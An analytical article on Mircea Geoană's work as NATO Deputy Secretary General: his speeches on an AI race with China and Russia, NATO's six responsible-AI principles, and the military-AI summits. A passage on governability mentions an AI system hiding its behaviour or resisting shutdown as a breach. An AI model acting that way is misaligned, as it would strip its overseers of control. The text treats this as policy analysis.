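# Mircea Geoană on NATO's responsible AI principles and emerging defence technology

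## Who Geoană is and what his NATO post let him do

Mircea Geoană (born 1958) is a Romanian diplomat and politician who served from 2019 to 2024 as Deputy Secretary General of NATO, the military alliance of North American and European states. He was its second most senior civilian official. In speeches to technology companies, investors, researchers and officials, he argued that NATO was in a race with China and Russia over new technology, that it should adopt AI quickly under published ethical principles, and that it needed start-ups to do so. NATO's member states, which it calls Allies, numbered 30 for most of his term and 32 by its end.

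Geoană came to NATO from diplomacy and party politics. He was Romania's ambassador to the United States from 1996 to 2000 and its foreign minister from 2000 to 2004, when Romania negotiated its entry into the alliance. He then served in the Romanian Senate until 2016 and was its president for nearly three of those years.

Jens Stoltenberg, then NATO's Secretary General, announced Geoană's appointment as Deputy Secretary General in July 2019, praising his support for the transatlantic bond and his long experience as a statesman. Some biographies date the start of his term to that month, but he took up the post on 17 October 2019, according to NATO (2019), the day after the Allies' ambassadors said goodbye to his American predecessor, Rose Gottemoeller. He was the first person from Central and Eastern Europe to hold the post.

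He left NATO in September 2024 to run for president of Romania and finished sixth. He now heads Aspen Institute Romania, a non-profit he also led before joining NATO. He has stayed involved with defence technology. Biggs (2025) interviewed him about private firms' role in military innovation. In May 2026 he gave opening remarks at Aspen Institute Romania's *Strategic Dialogue Romania-Poland-Ukraine* (2026), a meeting of officials and arms makers from the three countries.

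### What a Deputy Secretary General can do

NATO's member governments, not its officials, make its decisions, and the alliance has worked by consensus since its founding in 1949. There is no voting in the North Atlantic Council, where every Ally has a seat, or in the committees below it. Talks continue until every government can accept the result, so one unwilling Ally can stop a proposal. Each country keeps "complete sovereignty and responsibility for its own decisions", according to NATO's *North Atlantic Council (NAC)*.

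NATO describes the deputy's job as assisting the Secretary General, standing in when the Secretary General is away and chairing several senior committees. Geoană could therefore convene meetings and steer discussion. In September 2020, for instance, he chaired a Council meeting with Margrethe Vestager, who led the European Commission's work on digital policy. He could not make rules, order purchases or command troops. His job also included presenting positions the Allies had already agreed. After the Munich Security Conference of February 2023, NATO (2023) reported that he had "conveyed NATO's messages" on industry and innovation to ministers and company representatives.

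An episode from 2021 suggests the limits of Geoană's post. In March, Geoană (2021) told CYBERSEC, a cybersecurity conference, about a Defence Innovation Initiative that Stoltenberg had proposed to the Allies. The plan ran into "political roadblocks", Soare (2021) writes in *Innovation as Adaptation*, a policy brief for the German Marshall Fund. By June the Allies had settled on a looser arrangement, a start-up accelerator later known as DIANA, which each government could choose to join. So when Geoană said that NATO "will" do something, he was either reporting a decision that governments had made or hoping for one.

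### The Innovation Board

Geoană worked mainly through the Innovation Board, which NATO set up in 2020 and which he chaired. According to Soare, its task was to carry out NATO's technology roadmap and coordinate innovation policy across the alliance. Senior leaders met on the board to find out what was blocking progress and look for practical ways round it (NATO, 2020). They came from both the civilian and military sides of NATO (NATO, *Collaboration drives Innovation*, 2022).

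The board's members all came from within NATO. NATO's *Innovation and technology*, an overview updated in November 2026, still describes the board as an internal structure, separate from the committees where the Allies' representatives sit. A board of this kind can coordinate NATO's agencies and commands, but it has no authority over national defence ministries, which buy most of the alliance's equipment.

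At an early meeting on 28 September 2020, the board met 12 outside advisers from industry and academia, whom Stoltenberg had appointed that summer. They urged NATO to treat data as a strategic resource, study quantum technologies closely, rethink how it dealt with companies outside the defence sector and develop strong ethical principles. NATO's staff were then responsible for following up. Soare reports that by mid-2021 the board had also presented white papers on all of NATO's priority technologies.

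Geoană also had an informal title, NATO's "champion of innovation". In May 2021 he told Defence Disrupted, a conference for defence start-ups, that Stoltenberg had asked him to take on the role, which he called "not an easy task" (NATO published the transcript). At the end of the session the host asked which technological advance the alliance most needed in the next five years. Geoană named no technology and said that NATO most needed a culture of innovation. The answer suited his role, since he worked by chairing and persuading.

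### The list of technologies, and why AI stood out

NATO's leaders agreed the roadmap in London in December 2019, less than two months after Geoană arrived, so he inherited the list that he went on to promote. Allied Command Transformation, the NATO command in Norfolk, Virginia, that plans for future warfare, had developed the first version. The roadmap covers what NATO calls emerging and disruptive technologies, its name for the new technologies it ranks as most important for defence. The leaders chose seven areas:

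- data
- AI
- autonomy, meaning machines that can act without constant human control
- quantum technologies
- biotechnology and human enhancement
- hypersonic technologies, for flight at more than five times the speed of sound
- space

The list has changed twice since. In February 2022 defence ministers added novel materials and manufacturing, and also energy and propulsion. A year later they added next-generation communications networks and dropped data, because they considered data work by then a normal part of everything NATO did. The list still has nine areas as of late 2026.

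Seven years after the London meeting, the Allies are still writing a separate strategy or plan for each area. The first of the new ones, on AI, came in October 2021. Others followed on autonomy in 2022, quantum technologies in 2023, biotechnology in 2024 and communications networks in June 2026.

At a July 2021 summit of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an American advisory body, Geoană explained why he put AI first. Geoană (2021) said AI was "the most pervasive" of the new technologies, especially in combination with others such as big data, autonomy or biotechnology. NATO (2021) opened its summary of the panel with that phrase. That November, at GoTech World, a technology event for Central and Eastern Europe, Geoană similarly described AI and big data as the drivers of many other innovations.

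Geoană was talking about breadth of use. AI can sort satellite data, steer a drone or speed up a search for new drugs, whereas a hypersonic missile is one kind of weapon. This breadth does not imply that AI was the most mature of the seven technologies in 2021, or the most dangerous. He also had a tactical reason for starting with AI, since he expected others to copy whatever standard NATO set early.

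### Dual-use technology and the 90 percent estimate

Much of the list is dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, such as a drone that can inspect power lines or watch a trench. NATO Allied Command Transformation defines it as technology focused on commercial markets that may also have defence applications. Geoană was interested in this movement from the market to the military. He told CYBERSEC in March 2021 that governments had largely driven nuclear technology, GPS and the early internet, while civilian companies and start-ups now drove most of the work on AI, quantum technologies and biotechnology. At Defence Disrupted two months later, he said this put NATO on the demand side, as a big customer for things that other people invent.

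In July 2021, answering a question at the American summit, Geoană said that the private sector and academia produce 90 percent of what defence and security use. He excluded hypersonic weapons from that figure because governments still did that research themselves.

The figure is weak evidence. He gave no source for it, and NATO's transcribers marked the words just after the number as inaudible, so the exact claim is uncertain. It also combines universities with companies, although governments pay for a good deal of university research. It is unclear whether he was counting finished equipment or the research behind it. Private firms have long built most Western weapons, so the claim would be nearly trivial if he meant equipment. A claim about research would be striking and would need data on who spends what.

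Others made the general point without a figure. In a statement by DIGITALEUROPE (2021), Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the trade association and one of NATO's 12 outside advisers, said that "most" technology innovation came from the private sector. Geoană's argument for working with start-ups requires only that weaker claim. The 90 percent figure is best read as a loose way of saying "nearly all of it".

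### The main speeches

Geoană usually gave his technology speeches to people whom NATO wanted to attract and who might never have thought of working with it. He gave few of these speeches to soldiers.

| Date | Occasion | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| 28 September 2020 | HumanAIze, an online forum on AI | Business leaders, philosophers, neuroscientists, artists, researchers |
| 25 November 2020 | NATO-Private Sector Dialogue, hosted by the think tank GLOBSEC | Private companies |
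| 18 March 2021 | CYBERSEC | Cybersecurity and technology policy specialists |
| 19 May 2021 | Defence Disrupted | Defence start-ups |
| 13 July 2021 | Summit of the US National Security Commission on AI | American officials, defence researchers, technology funders |
| November 2021 | GoTech World | Technology companies from Romania and its region |
| 15 June 2022 | Keynote on innovation | Start-ups and investors |
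| 4 November 2022 | Speech on innovation | Innovators and founders |
| 27 November 2023 | Responsible Innovation conference, Brussels | Participants in a conference run by Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and NATO staff |
| 2024 | Brussels Forum, panel on NATO's 75 years | Foreign-policy specialists |

Geoană's message changed over time. At HumanAIze, Geoană (2020) acknowledged that the mixed audience might be surprised to hear a NATO official speak so passionately about AI, and he spent much of the speech explaining why it mattered to the alliance. NATO reported that at the GLOBSEC event that November he called emerging technology a "grey rhino", a large danger that everyone can see coming. In his June 2022 keynote (NATO, 2022) and his November speech that year (NATO, 2022), he told founders about a new fund that might invest in their companies. A year later in Brussels, he spoke about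 responsible development (NATO, 2023).

### His own emphases and NATO's wording

Other NATO officials said much of what Geoană said, often in the same words, so a line that sounds like personal conviction may be standard NATO wording. One way to check is to look for the same words elsewhere, preferably earlier. In a foreword for a NATO magazine, *NATO Gearing Up to Keep the Edge*, Geoană (2021) wrote that future security depended on the ability to "understand, adopt, and implement" new technologies. Stoltenberg had used the same three verbs, also about future security, at a meeting that NATO reported on 1 October 2019, before Geoană started work. The full sentence is in Army Recognition's *NATO ambassadors and military leaders meet to discuss disruptive technologies*.

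At CYBERSEC, Geoană wanted NATO to be "the global driver of a values-based approach to defence innovation". That wording closely resembles a line in the first annual report that the outside advisers had just published, which he praised in the same speech. Soare quotes the report as saying that NATO was well placed to be "a global driver of a values-based innovation agenda". Soare treats "technological edge", which appears in nearly every speech Geoană gave, as a standard part of how NATO signals to its rivals.

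David van Weel, another senior NATO official, also told the story about GPS and the internet in Defence Procurement International's *How can NATO regain its technological and innovative edge?* in 2024. He told it after Geoană did, so this shows only that the two men shared an argument.

In September 2020, and again in July 2021, Geoană told audiences, accurately, that he had spent about half his life under communism. He was 31 when the regime fell in December 1989 and 62 on both occasions. In an interview with the news agency AGERPRES, reported in Stiripesurse's *Mircea Geoana*, he said Romania's dictatorship had been longer and more brutal than others in the region, and that this had slowed the country's path to NATO. In the speeches he used this history to argue that free societies innovate better than closed ones. That claim was common at NATO, whose reform programme of those years, NATO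 2030, also treated the creativity of democratic societies as a strategic asset.

The other personal theme is his region. He spoke of the alliance's inventors as stretching from Silicon Valley to Estonia in one speech and to the Black Sea in another, and at GoTech World he said he was heartened to see more innovators coming from Romania and its neighbours. Some of this is a guest speaker's courtesy, but he made a practical case for it at Defence Disrupted, in an unscripted answer to a question. He said that not every Ally has deep capital markets, wealthy universities or much venture capital, and that part of NATO's job was to spread innovation to its smaller and newer members. Soare had the same worry a month later, writing that the accelerator the Allies had just agreed on might split the alliance into technology haves and have-nots.

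## The race with China and Russia, and the AI risks he named

Geoană's concern for the smaller Allies was part of a larger worry that NATO as a whole could lose its lead in technology. On 28 September 2020 he told the HumanAIze forum that the West might be "on the verge of a new 'Sputnik Moment'", in which non-Western powers could overtake it. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, and a "Sputnik moment" has since come to mean the shock of discovering that a rival is ahead.

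In that speech he spoke of "authoritarian regimes" that misuse AI to destabilise democracies, and of competitors who might prefer not to face the ethical questions, but he did not name China or Russia. A month later, at an event held by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, he called China the first competitor to have "all the ingredients of global supremacy on technology", as Golden (2020) reports in *The transatlantic alliance needs to work together to gain technological edge*. He meant that China could both develop technology and sell it, through the Belt and Road Initiative, its overseas investment programme.

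In March 2021 Geoană (2021) told the European Parliament's committee on AI that Russia and China were pursuing AI "at pace, with little regard for human rights and data privacy". He repeated the line almost word for word at the American AI summit in July, so it was probably prepared text. He also said at the summit that the technological race was probably the most intense "in centuries".

Geoană (2022) took a darker tone in October 2022 at NATO Edge, a technology conference. Days earlier, Xi Jinping had told the Chinese Communist Party's congress that China should prevail in strategically important technologies. "This is not a benign competition," Geoană said, adding that if authoritarian ideals prevailed, "our very freedom would be at stake".

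In June 2021 Geoană explained what kind of race he meant when an Italian naval officer at the University of Chicago's business school asked how NATO would master the new technologies. Geoană (2021) replied that NATO as an organisation is not in the business of inventing things. It was in "a race for adoption", which means getting good technology into military service, whoever invented it.

### What he said of each rival, before and after the invasion of Ukraine

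Before 2022 Geoană usually mentioned China and Russia together. "China and Russia are racing to develop new technologies," Geoană (2021) told a Bulgarian conference on AI and cybersecurity that September, and he used the same words at GoTech World in November. When he discussed China alone, he talked mostly about its size and reach. In Chicago he listed the world's largest fleet, the second-largest defence budget, military bases in Africa and heavy investment in European infrastructure. He also pointed out that NATO's 2010 Strategic Concept, which sets out its view of the world, treated Russia as a possible partner and did not mention China.

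After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Geoană described Russia and China as different kinds of threat. That May he spoke of Russia's hypersonic missiles, cyber weapons and disinformation, and of China's work to lead the world in AI by 2030, according to NATO (2022). At NATO Edge he described Russia as an invader that also carried out assassinations on Allied soil and interfered in elections, and China as the technological rival. So the AI race in his later speeches is mainly with China, while Russia is dangerous because of how it uses tools it already has. The war sharpened this distinction, but he had already singled out China's AI ambitions in July 2021.

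At a public forum during NATO's July 2023 summit in Vilnius, Geoană said that allies had to pay for both advanced technology and conventional forces, and he called the choice between them a "false dilemma". Many people had expected future wars to need advanced technology and smaller forces, he said, but the war in Ukraine had brought "high-intensity warfare" back to Europe.

Geoană spoke more harshly about China as it drew closer to Russia. In June 2022 he told start-ups and investors that China had for the first time joined Russia in openly challenging core security principles (NATO, 2022). In May 2023 he still told the NATO Parliamentary Assembly, a body of legislators from Allied countries, that "China is not our adversary", and warned them not to replace dependence on Russian gas with dependence on Chinese rare earths (Geoană, 2023). By mid-2024 he saw "a true alignment" between the two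 governments. In *NATO Deputy Secretary General Mircea Geoană Sits Down With Roar News*, Schnecker's interview for a London student newspaper, Geoană claimed that 70 percent of the main microprocessors in Russian military equipment came from China, but gave no source for the figure.

At NATO's Washington summit that July, he went further and called China "a threat to our security" because it was helping to fuel Russia's war, though he added that it was not an enemy. The Allies had just agreed a communiqué calling China an "enabler" of the war, so he was largely presenting their position (Murray and Paternoster, 2024, *'China is a threat to our security,' NATO deputy chief tells Euronews*). China denies giving Russia military assistance.

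By November 2026, when Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, Geoană no longer had to follow a NATO line. Journalists had asked Putin whether the meeting was a new Yalta, referring to the 1945 conference where the victors of the Second World War planned the peace, and he had nodded. Geoană rejected the comparison in Antena 3 CNN's *E un început de nouă ordine mondială, dar nu doar în 3* (2026). He said the Soviet Union was among the winners at Yalta, whereas Russia was now militarily vulnerable in Ukraine. He thought the real danger to Romania was public discontent, which Russia could exploit before the 2028 elections. Since 2022 he had similarly described Russia as doing much of its damage through political interference.

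### The argument, and his faith in open societies

Put together from these speeches, his case for speed runs as follows:

1. China and Russia are developing and adopting AI quickly, and ethical concerns do little to slow them.
2. If they took the lead, free societies would be in danger.
3. Open societies innovate better than closed ones.
4. No country, company or organisation can keep up alone.
5. The Allies should therefore move faster, and together.

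He described two different consequences of losing the technological lead. In Chicago he said that whoever has the technological edge eventually gets the political and military edge too, which would leave democracies exposed. At the Atlantic Council he said that losing the lead would also put at risk "a few centuries of Western domination in technology". Geoană wanted partners outside the West, but someone in India or Brazil might well want free societies to be safe and see no reason to preserve Western domination.

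Geoană's most frequent claim was about open societies. In November 2021 he called them "the only way" for NATO to keep its edge. He said at Defence Disrupted in 2022 that this was because creative people in free countries can challenge accepted ideas without fear of reprisals. This is plausible, but his evidence was his own experience of communism and the alliance's wealth of universities, researchers and start-ups. He did not compare what open and closed societies had produced. Sputnik counts against his claim, because a closed society launched the first satellite in a field that its government had chosen to fund.

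His belief that open societies innovate better also seems to conflict with his fear that NATO could be overtaken. He came closest to resolving this at the American summit in July 2021, where he said there was no way adversaries could overtake the West "if – and only if – we step up our game", recognise weaknesses and cooperate. On this view, openness is an advantage that the West can waste. The history of Sputnik fits this view better, since the United States responded with money and new institutions and landed people on the Moon in 1969.

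The condition makes his position consistent but the claim about open societies hard to test, because he could credit openness if the West stayed ahead and blame a failure to step up if it fell behind. His Chicago remark about adoption suggests a more useful version of the claim, that open societies may well be better at inventing things but their armed forces may still be slow to buy and use them. That would explain how he could say in Vilnius that the Allies' innovation ecosystem had "absolutely no rival" and still tell them to hurry.

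### Objections to the race argument

A student in Chicago asked him whether all this implied competition at a time when the world needed more cooperation. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had raised a similar worry in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They argued that talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing yet, because it makes governments feel insecure and hinders cooperation. Once a race starts, each side has a reason to cut corners on safety, since a more careful developer may fall behind.

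Geoană told the student that competition and cooperation could coexist. He wanted to work with China on climate change and on rules for cyberspace and outer space, and said NATO had no desire for a new Cold War. He also acknowledged the tension between speed and care. Văcărescu, in *Geoană*, a report for Radio Moldova, quotes him as saying that balancing technological progress and ethics would be "the defining struggle of our era". This partly answers the objection, as does the fact that he nearly always paired speed with responsible use. But he treated the two as compatible and gave no rule for cases where they conflict, such as when a system needs another year of testing and a rival is about to field its own. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh worry about such cases.

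Another objection is that Geoană was unfair to China. In December 2021, five months after the American summit, China submitted a position paper on military AI to a United Nations conference on conventional weapons. In it, China called for human control over weapons and urged states not to seek absolute military advantage through AI, so it is too simple to say that China ignores the ethics of military AI. But Geoană's charge was about human rights and data privacy, and a paper on weapons does little to answer concerns about surveillance at home. A published position also does not prove good conduct, and neither do NATO's principles.

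Geoană was more careful when another Chicago student challenged him. She worked for what she described as China's largest AI company, said its number one rule was not to work with the military, and asked what threat Chinese AI posed. Geoană said he was not "finger-pointing anyone". He was concerned that states or terrorist groups might misuse products that companies had made for civilians, and he gave population surveillance as one example of a security use. This claim is narrower and easier to defend than his line about Russia and China, but it also applies to American companies' products.

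Some of his fellow speakers doubted that the West was losing. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, told the Atlantic Council event in 2020 that China was catching up fairly quickly but "the West is still ahead". At the 2021 summit an audience member asked how democracies "got behind". Geoană did not answer, but Stavros Lambrinidis, then the EU's ambassador in Washington, and Mathias Cormann, head of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, rejected the premise.

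Six years after the Sputnik speech, the United States still leads China in the AI models that the public can use. As of December 2026, the strongest come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. But China leads in models that anyone can download. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, first among them.

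Geoană had said only that the West "might" be overtaken, and a lead of months is small enough to justify concern. Such a small lead is harder to reconcile with his view of closed societies, since China has come this close without the freedoms he thought essential. Comparing public models is also a poor way to judge who is ahead in adopting AI, because an army that quickly puts the second-best model to use may be better off than one that takes five years to buy the best.

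### The AI risks he named

Most of the dangers Geoană listed come from what other people might do with AI or with Western technology. He put hostile use first. At the European Parliament, he gave the example of cyber-attacks on hospitals and others responding to the pandemic. NATO had condemned these attacks in 2020. He did not say that the attackers had used AI, so the example shows hostile intent more than a danger specific to AI.

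Geoană raised technology theft in several speeches. At HumanAIze he called for a far more comprehensive fight against intellectual property theft and "nefarious" foreign investment. At the European Parliament five months later he widened this to "licit and illicit technology transfers", which includes legal purchases of Western know-how. This concern later contributed to NATO's plans to screen investors in start-ups.

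He often pointed to Moldova, Romania's neighbour, which is seeking to join the EU, when discussing disinformation. Mînzat's *Mircea Geoană*, another Radio Moldova report, describes a video message to a conference in Chișinău in which he urged the country to use AI tools against propaganda and fake news from Moscow. In April 2024 he said anyone who wanted to know what Russian interference in European elections might look like should watch Moldova. "I don't even want to think about what might happen" in Romania's presidential election, he added, according to European Pravda's *NATO Deputy Secretary General anticipates surge in Russian cyberattacks and disinformation* (2024). He later stood in that election. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled it in December 2024, after declassified intelligence documents described a coordinated online campaign for the surprise winner of the first round.

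Bias is the main exception to this pattern, because it is a fault in the technology itself. At HumanAIze he said that AI tools could deepen inequalities through their inherent biases, but could also help challenge stereotypes. He mentioned data protection and the effect on jobs in the same speech, without going into either.

Geoană did not discuss AI systems escaping human control in his talks at HumanAIze, the European Parliament, Defence Disrupted in 2021, the American AI summit, GoTech World or NATO Edge. He came closest at Defence Disrupted, where he said many citizens, especially young people, were concerned about autonomous weapons. He presented this as a public worry about morality and a reason for dialogue with companies. In Chicago he said AI could "lead specific military operations" and that this had to be "done properly", but he did not say what role people should have.

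Few politicians discussed the subject in 2020 and 2021, so the omission is unsurprising. The subject was much more prominent by 22 May 2023, when he told the Parliamentary Assembly that AI and other new technologies could "pose great risks for freedom and to our societies". Eight days later, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. By then NATO had adopted the principle of governability, under which people should be able to switch off an AI system that behaves in unintended ways.

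## Responsible use: the six principles and the claim to set a gold standard

Governability is one of the six Principles of Responsible Use in NATO's first AI strategy. NATO (2021) announced that defence ministers had agreed the strategy on 21 October 2021, but it published only a summary. According to NATO's summary, the principles apply to every kind of AI and to every stage of a system's life. They are a "baseline" for the Allies, some of which already had principles of their own. NATO and the Allies make these commitments:

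- Lawfulness: they will develop and use AI in accordance with national and international law, including human rights law and international humanitarian law, which covers conduct in war.
- Responsibility and accountability: they will apply "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and humans will be clearly responsible for what the AI does.
- Explainability and traceability: people will be able to understand an AI application to an appropriate degree, and to review its sources and the procedures behind it.
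- Reliability: each application will have explicit, well-defined uses and will undergo tests of its safety, security and robustness in those uses for as long as it exists.
- Governability: people will be able to interact with the AI appropriately, detect and avoid unintended consequences, and disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.
- Bias mitigation: they will take active steps to minimise unintended bias in AI applications and data sets.

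A month before the ministers met, Geoană told a Bulgarian conference that accountability and governability would be at the core of the strategy, as NATO (2021) reported.

Governability is harder to achieve than it sounds. An off switch helps only if someone notices the problem in time, which requires a clear idea of what the system was meant to do. That purpose is easier to write down for a program that spots tanks than for a chatbot that summarises reports and drafts plans. Switching a system off can also be dangerous, since a crew that shuts down a malfunctioning missile defence system loses its protection against missiles.

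Governability does not require a person to approve each action, and it covers only unintended behaviour. A system that does exactly what its owners want could therefore satisfy it while harming people it should not harm, and preventing that falls to the principle of lawfulness. As worded, governability covers the loss of human control that Geoană left out of his main speeches, because a system that hid its behaviour or resisted shutdown would breach it. In its summary, NATO promises testing but does not specify a method for detecting such a system.

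### An illustration from intelligence analysis

In March 2021, Geoană (2021) told the European Parliament that AI would improve intelligence analysis by finding more data more accurately and freeing up time "to interpret rather than identify" what was relevant.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a NATO headquarters receives 10,000 drone photographs a day. An AI tool picks out the 200 most likely to show military vehicles, and analysts study those.

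| Principle | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | The tool's users must obey the same laws as analysts who work without it | Which privacy law applies when one Ally takes the photographs and another uses them |
| Responsibility and accountability | A human answers for the tool's mistakes | Whether that is the analyst, the commander or the official who approved the purchase |
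| Explainability and traceability | Analysts can trace a photograph to its source and get some account of why the tool chose it | Whether a confidence score is enough of an account |
| Reliability | The headquarters tests the tool for this task, and again before using it for another, such as choosing targets | How many missed vehicles are too many |
| Governability | Staff can switch the tool off if it misbehaves | How they would notice |
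| Bias mitigation | Developers look for gaps in the training data, such as too few photographs taken in snow | Which gaps matter most, and when the developers have done enough |

If the tool wrongly picks out a tractor, an analyst will see the mistake, but nobody will notice if it misses a rocket launcher, because that photograph will be among the 9,800 it set aside. To use the tool responsibly, staff could check a random one in twenty of those, which would add 490 photographs to the original 200. That would more than triple the analysts' work, but the tool would still be well worth having because they would look at 690 photographs instead of 10,000.

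### Why Geoană thought ethics would help speed

At the American AI summit in July 2021, the panel's chair, Oracle chief executive Safra Catz, asked Geoană how NATO was prioritising new technologies. Geoană (2021) replied that the EU and the US Congress have the power to regulate, whereas NATO has "the power of standardisation". When NATO decides on a standard in defence and security, he said, "it almost automatically becomes the gold standard for that issue". He gave this as the reason for making the AI strategy one of NATO's first. In September he told the Bulgarian conference that NATO was committed to setting the standard for the ethical use of AI in defence.

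The claim was part of a wider argument that ethics and speed support each other:

1. An alliance can use AI effectively only if its members trust one another's use of it and the public trusts them all.
2. Clear, published principles build that trust.
3. Trust allows the Allies to share data and adopt AI faster.
4. Other countries take up NATO's standards, so early principles also shape how the rest of the world uses military AI.

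Geoană discussed trust mainly in his speech to the European Parliament, where he said that using AI effectively would require "full trust" and a willingness to share data. At the American summit, he added that NATO would communicate openly about its principles to build public trust.

Two other speakers on the July panel raised difficulties. Mathias Cormann of the OECD, who spoke next, said that "standards mean very little if they're not operationalised or implemented". The OECD had set its own AI principles in 2019, and 46 countries had adopted them. Cormann described what it was doing to get them used, including a public database for comparing national policies and a catalogue of practical tools for developers.

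Stavros Lambrinidis, the EU's ambassador, had already said that many countries "sit on the fence", being neither authoritarian nor members of clubs such as NATO. He warned that it would be "a fatal mistake" for Western governments to ignore these countries and act as if the West knew best. He still wanted democracies to set standards, because otherwise someone else would. Geoană agreed that democracies should put their own house in order before preaching to the undecided, but he did not explain how a standard written by 30 Allies would win those countries over.

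Cormann noted that the OECD principles became the basis for those of the G20, the group of large economies. China and Russia belong to the G20, so his example shows that a Western standard can reach rivals through a forum that includes them.

### How far a NATO standard reaches

Geoană's claim is strongest for technical standards. Armies outside NATO use its rifle cartridges because ammunition that fits many weapons is useful to anyone. Choosing an AI system that can be explained brings no similar compatibility benefit, because a system nobody can explain may still exchange data with allies' equipment. The six principles guide how Allies work together, but they do not bind China or Russia, and no outside body checks whether the Allies comply.

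The official wording was also more modest than Geoană's. The strategy's stated aim was for NATO and the Allies "to lead by example", which did not depend on others following them.

The Pentagon published its own responsible AI principles in February 2020, before NATO did. Five of NATO's six principles closely resemble them, and the main addition is lawfulness. *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, published in the American law and policy journal Just Security, credits the United States with bringing the idea of "responsible AI" into military affairs. Geoană acknowledged in July 2021 that NATO was drawing on the work of individual Allies and other organisations. NATO's achievement was to get 30 governments to agree, which the article says produced the first multinational policy framework of its kind.

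His argument about trust is more convincing for the Allies than for the public. A government may well share intelligence more readily if it knows that the recipients have promised to test their AI and keep humans responsible for it. But Geoană offered no polling or other evidence that published principles make citizens trust military AI, and a record of tests and mistakes would probably do more to earn their trust. NATO has also not published the full strategy, which fits poorly with his promise of openness because outsiders cannot see what ministers agreed beyond the principles.

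Critics have found the principles vague. In *NATO Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a commentary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Kaushik (2021) wrote that phrases such as "appropriate levels" and "appropriately understandable" needed explaining. He also pointed out that the summary did not mention lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input.

The vagueness probably helped the Allies to agree, because they differ on how much human control weapons need. *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question* (Oktenli, 2026) compares Germany, whose 2021 coalition agreement rejected lethal weapons that operate entirely without human control, with the United States, which permits them subject to "appropriate levels of human judgment". American officials describe that phrase as deliberately flexible. Both governments can sign a NATO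 text that calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

Oktenli's main objection is that these "are principles, not thresholds". He imagines two Allies whose systems form a single kill chain, the sequence from detecting a target to striking it. Only one requires a human to authorise each attack. If the chain runs faster than people can review it, the stricter Ally may discover afterwards that it took part in a strike its own rules forbid. Nobody has decided in advance whether responsibility would fall on the country that fired, the country whose sensors found the target, or the commander who configured the network. Oktenli proposes that each country state its threshold in machine-readable form, and that shared systems follow the strictest one and record which rule they applied.

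This criticism is stronger than the charge of vagueness, because the second principle promises clear human responsibility and Oktenli describes a case where it would be missing. He acknowledges that this gap is not yet a live crisis. It can also be fixed, and his proposal would fit within the existing principles.

NATO has largely answered such complaints by saying that the details will come later. In 2021 it described the principles as a foundation for more detailed best practices. In 2022 it adopted an Autonomy Implementation Plan. Nguyen (2024), an adviser at NATO headquarters, lists the plan among NATO's policies in *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO*. Oktenli counts it among NATO's real achievements in getting machines to work together, but says it leaves open whose rules govern their use.

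### Who signed at the military AI summits

If NATO's principles were becoming a gold standard, other countries should have been moving towards them. Three international summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) provide a partial test. South Korea and the Netherlands, which is a NATO member, started the series, and each summit produced a legally non-binding declaration.

| Summit | Declaration | Endorsing states | United States | China |
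|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | 57 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 61 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 on the day, 45 later | No | No |

The first figure comes from Just Security and the second from the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI*. For A Coruña, the lower figure comes from Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) and the higher one from the list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). Dawn leaves China out of the 2023 endorsers, but Just Security includes it, as does *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

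China signed the Call to Action in 2023, but this is only weak evidence against Geoană's claim that rivals care little for ethics, because the text called for little beyond more dialogue and sharing of good practice. Russia was not invited to The Hague or Seoul. India, Brazil and South Africa, the sort of countries Lambrinidis had in mind, attended the Hague meeting but did not endorse the text. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the commitments weak, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell questioned whether "responsible AI" could prevent unethical military uses at all.

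Support rose slightly in Seoul, then fell in A Coruña, where the text was more specific. The 2026 A Coruña declaration had 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, risk assessments and robust testing. Much of this overlaps with NATO's six principles, yet only 24 of the 32 Allies signed. The eight that did not sign include the United States, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. The other 21 signatories include Kenya, Ghana, Pakistan and the Philippines, so the ideas have gained support from some governments far from the North Atlantic but lost that of NATO's largest member.

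A government that did not sign may still be committed to responsible use. Several delegates told Reuters, in a report carried by Dawn, that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitate. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments want responsible limits but fear accepting them while adversaries do not. He nevertheless said, much as Geoană had, that speed and responsible use "go hand-in-hand".

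### The Review Board and the revised strategy

NATO set up its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board in October 2022 to put the principles into practice. Each Ally nominates one member, who may come from government, universities, companies or civil society. According to its published terms of reference, the board produces practical toolkits and a certification standard. People who run AI projects within NATO periodically assess their own compliance with the principles, and NATO's own bodies must meet the certification standard once the board issues it. National governments can choose whether to use these tools.

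The standard would certify the process an organisation uses to build and check its AI. A system built through a good process could still fail, but careless work would be easier to spot. The board must also make sure that its work does not "raise unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly. This is reasonable, since paperwork can delay a useful and harmless tool for months. But the arrangement falls short of independent inspection, because the same board has to encourage adoption and guard against its risks, while project leaders assess their own work.

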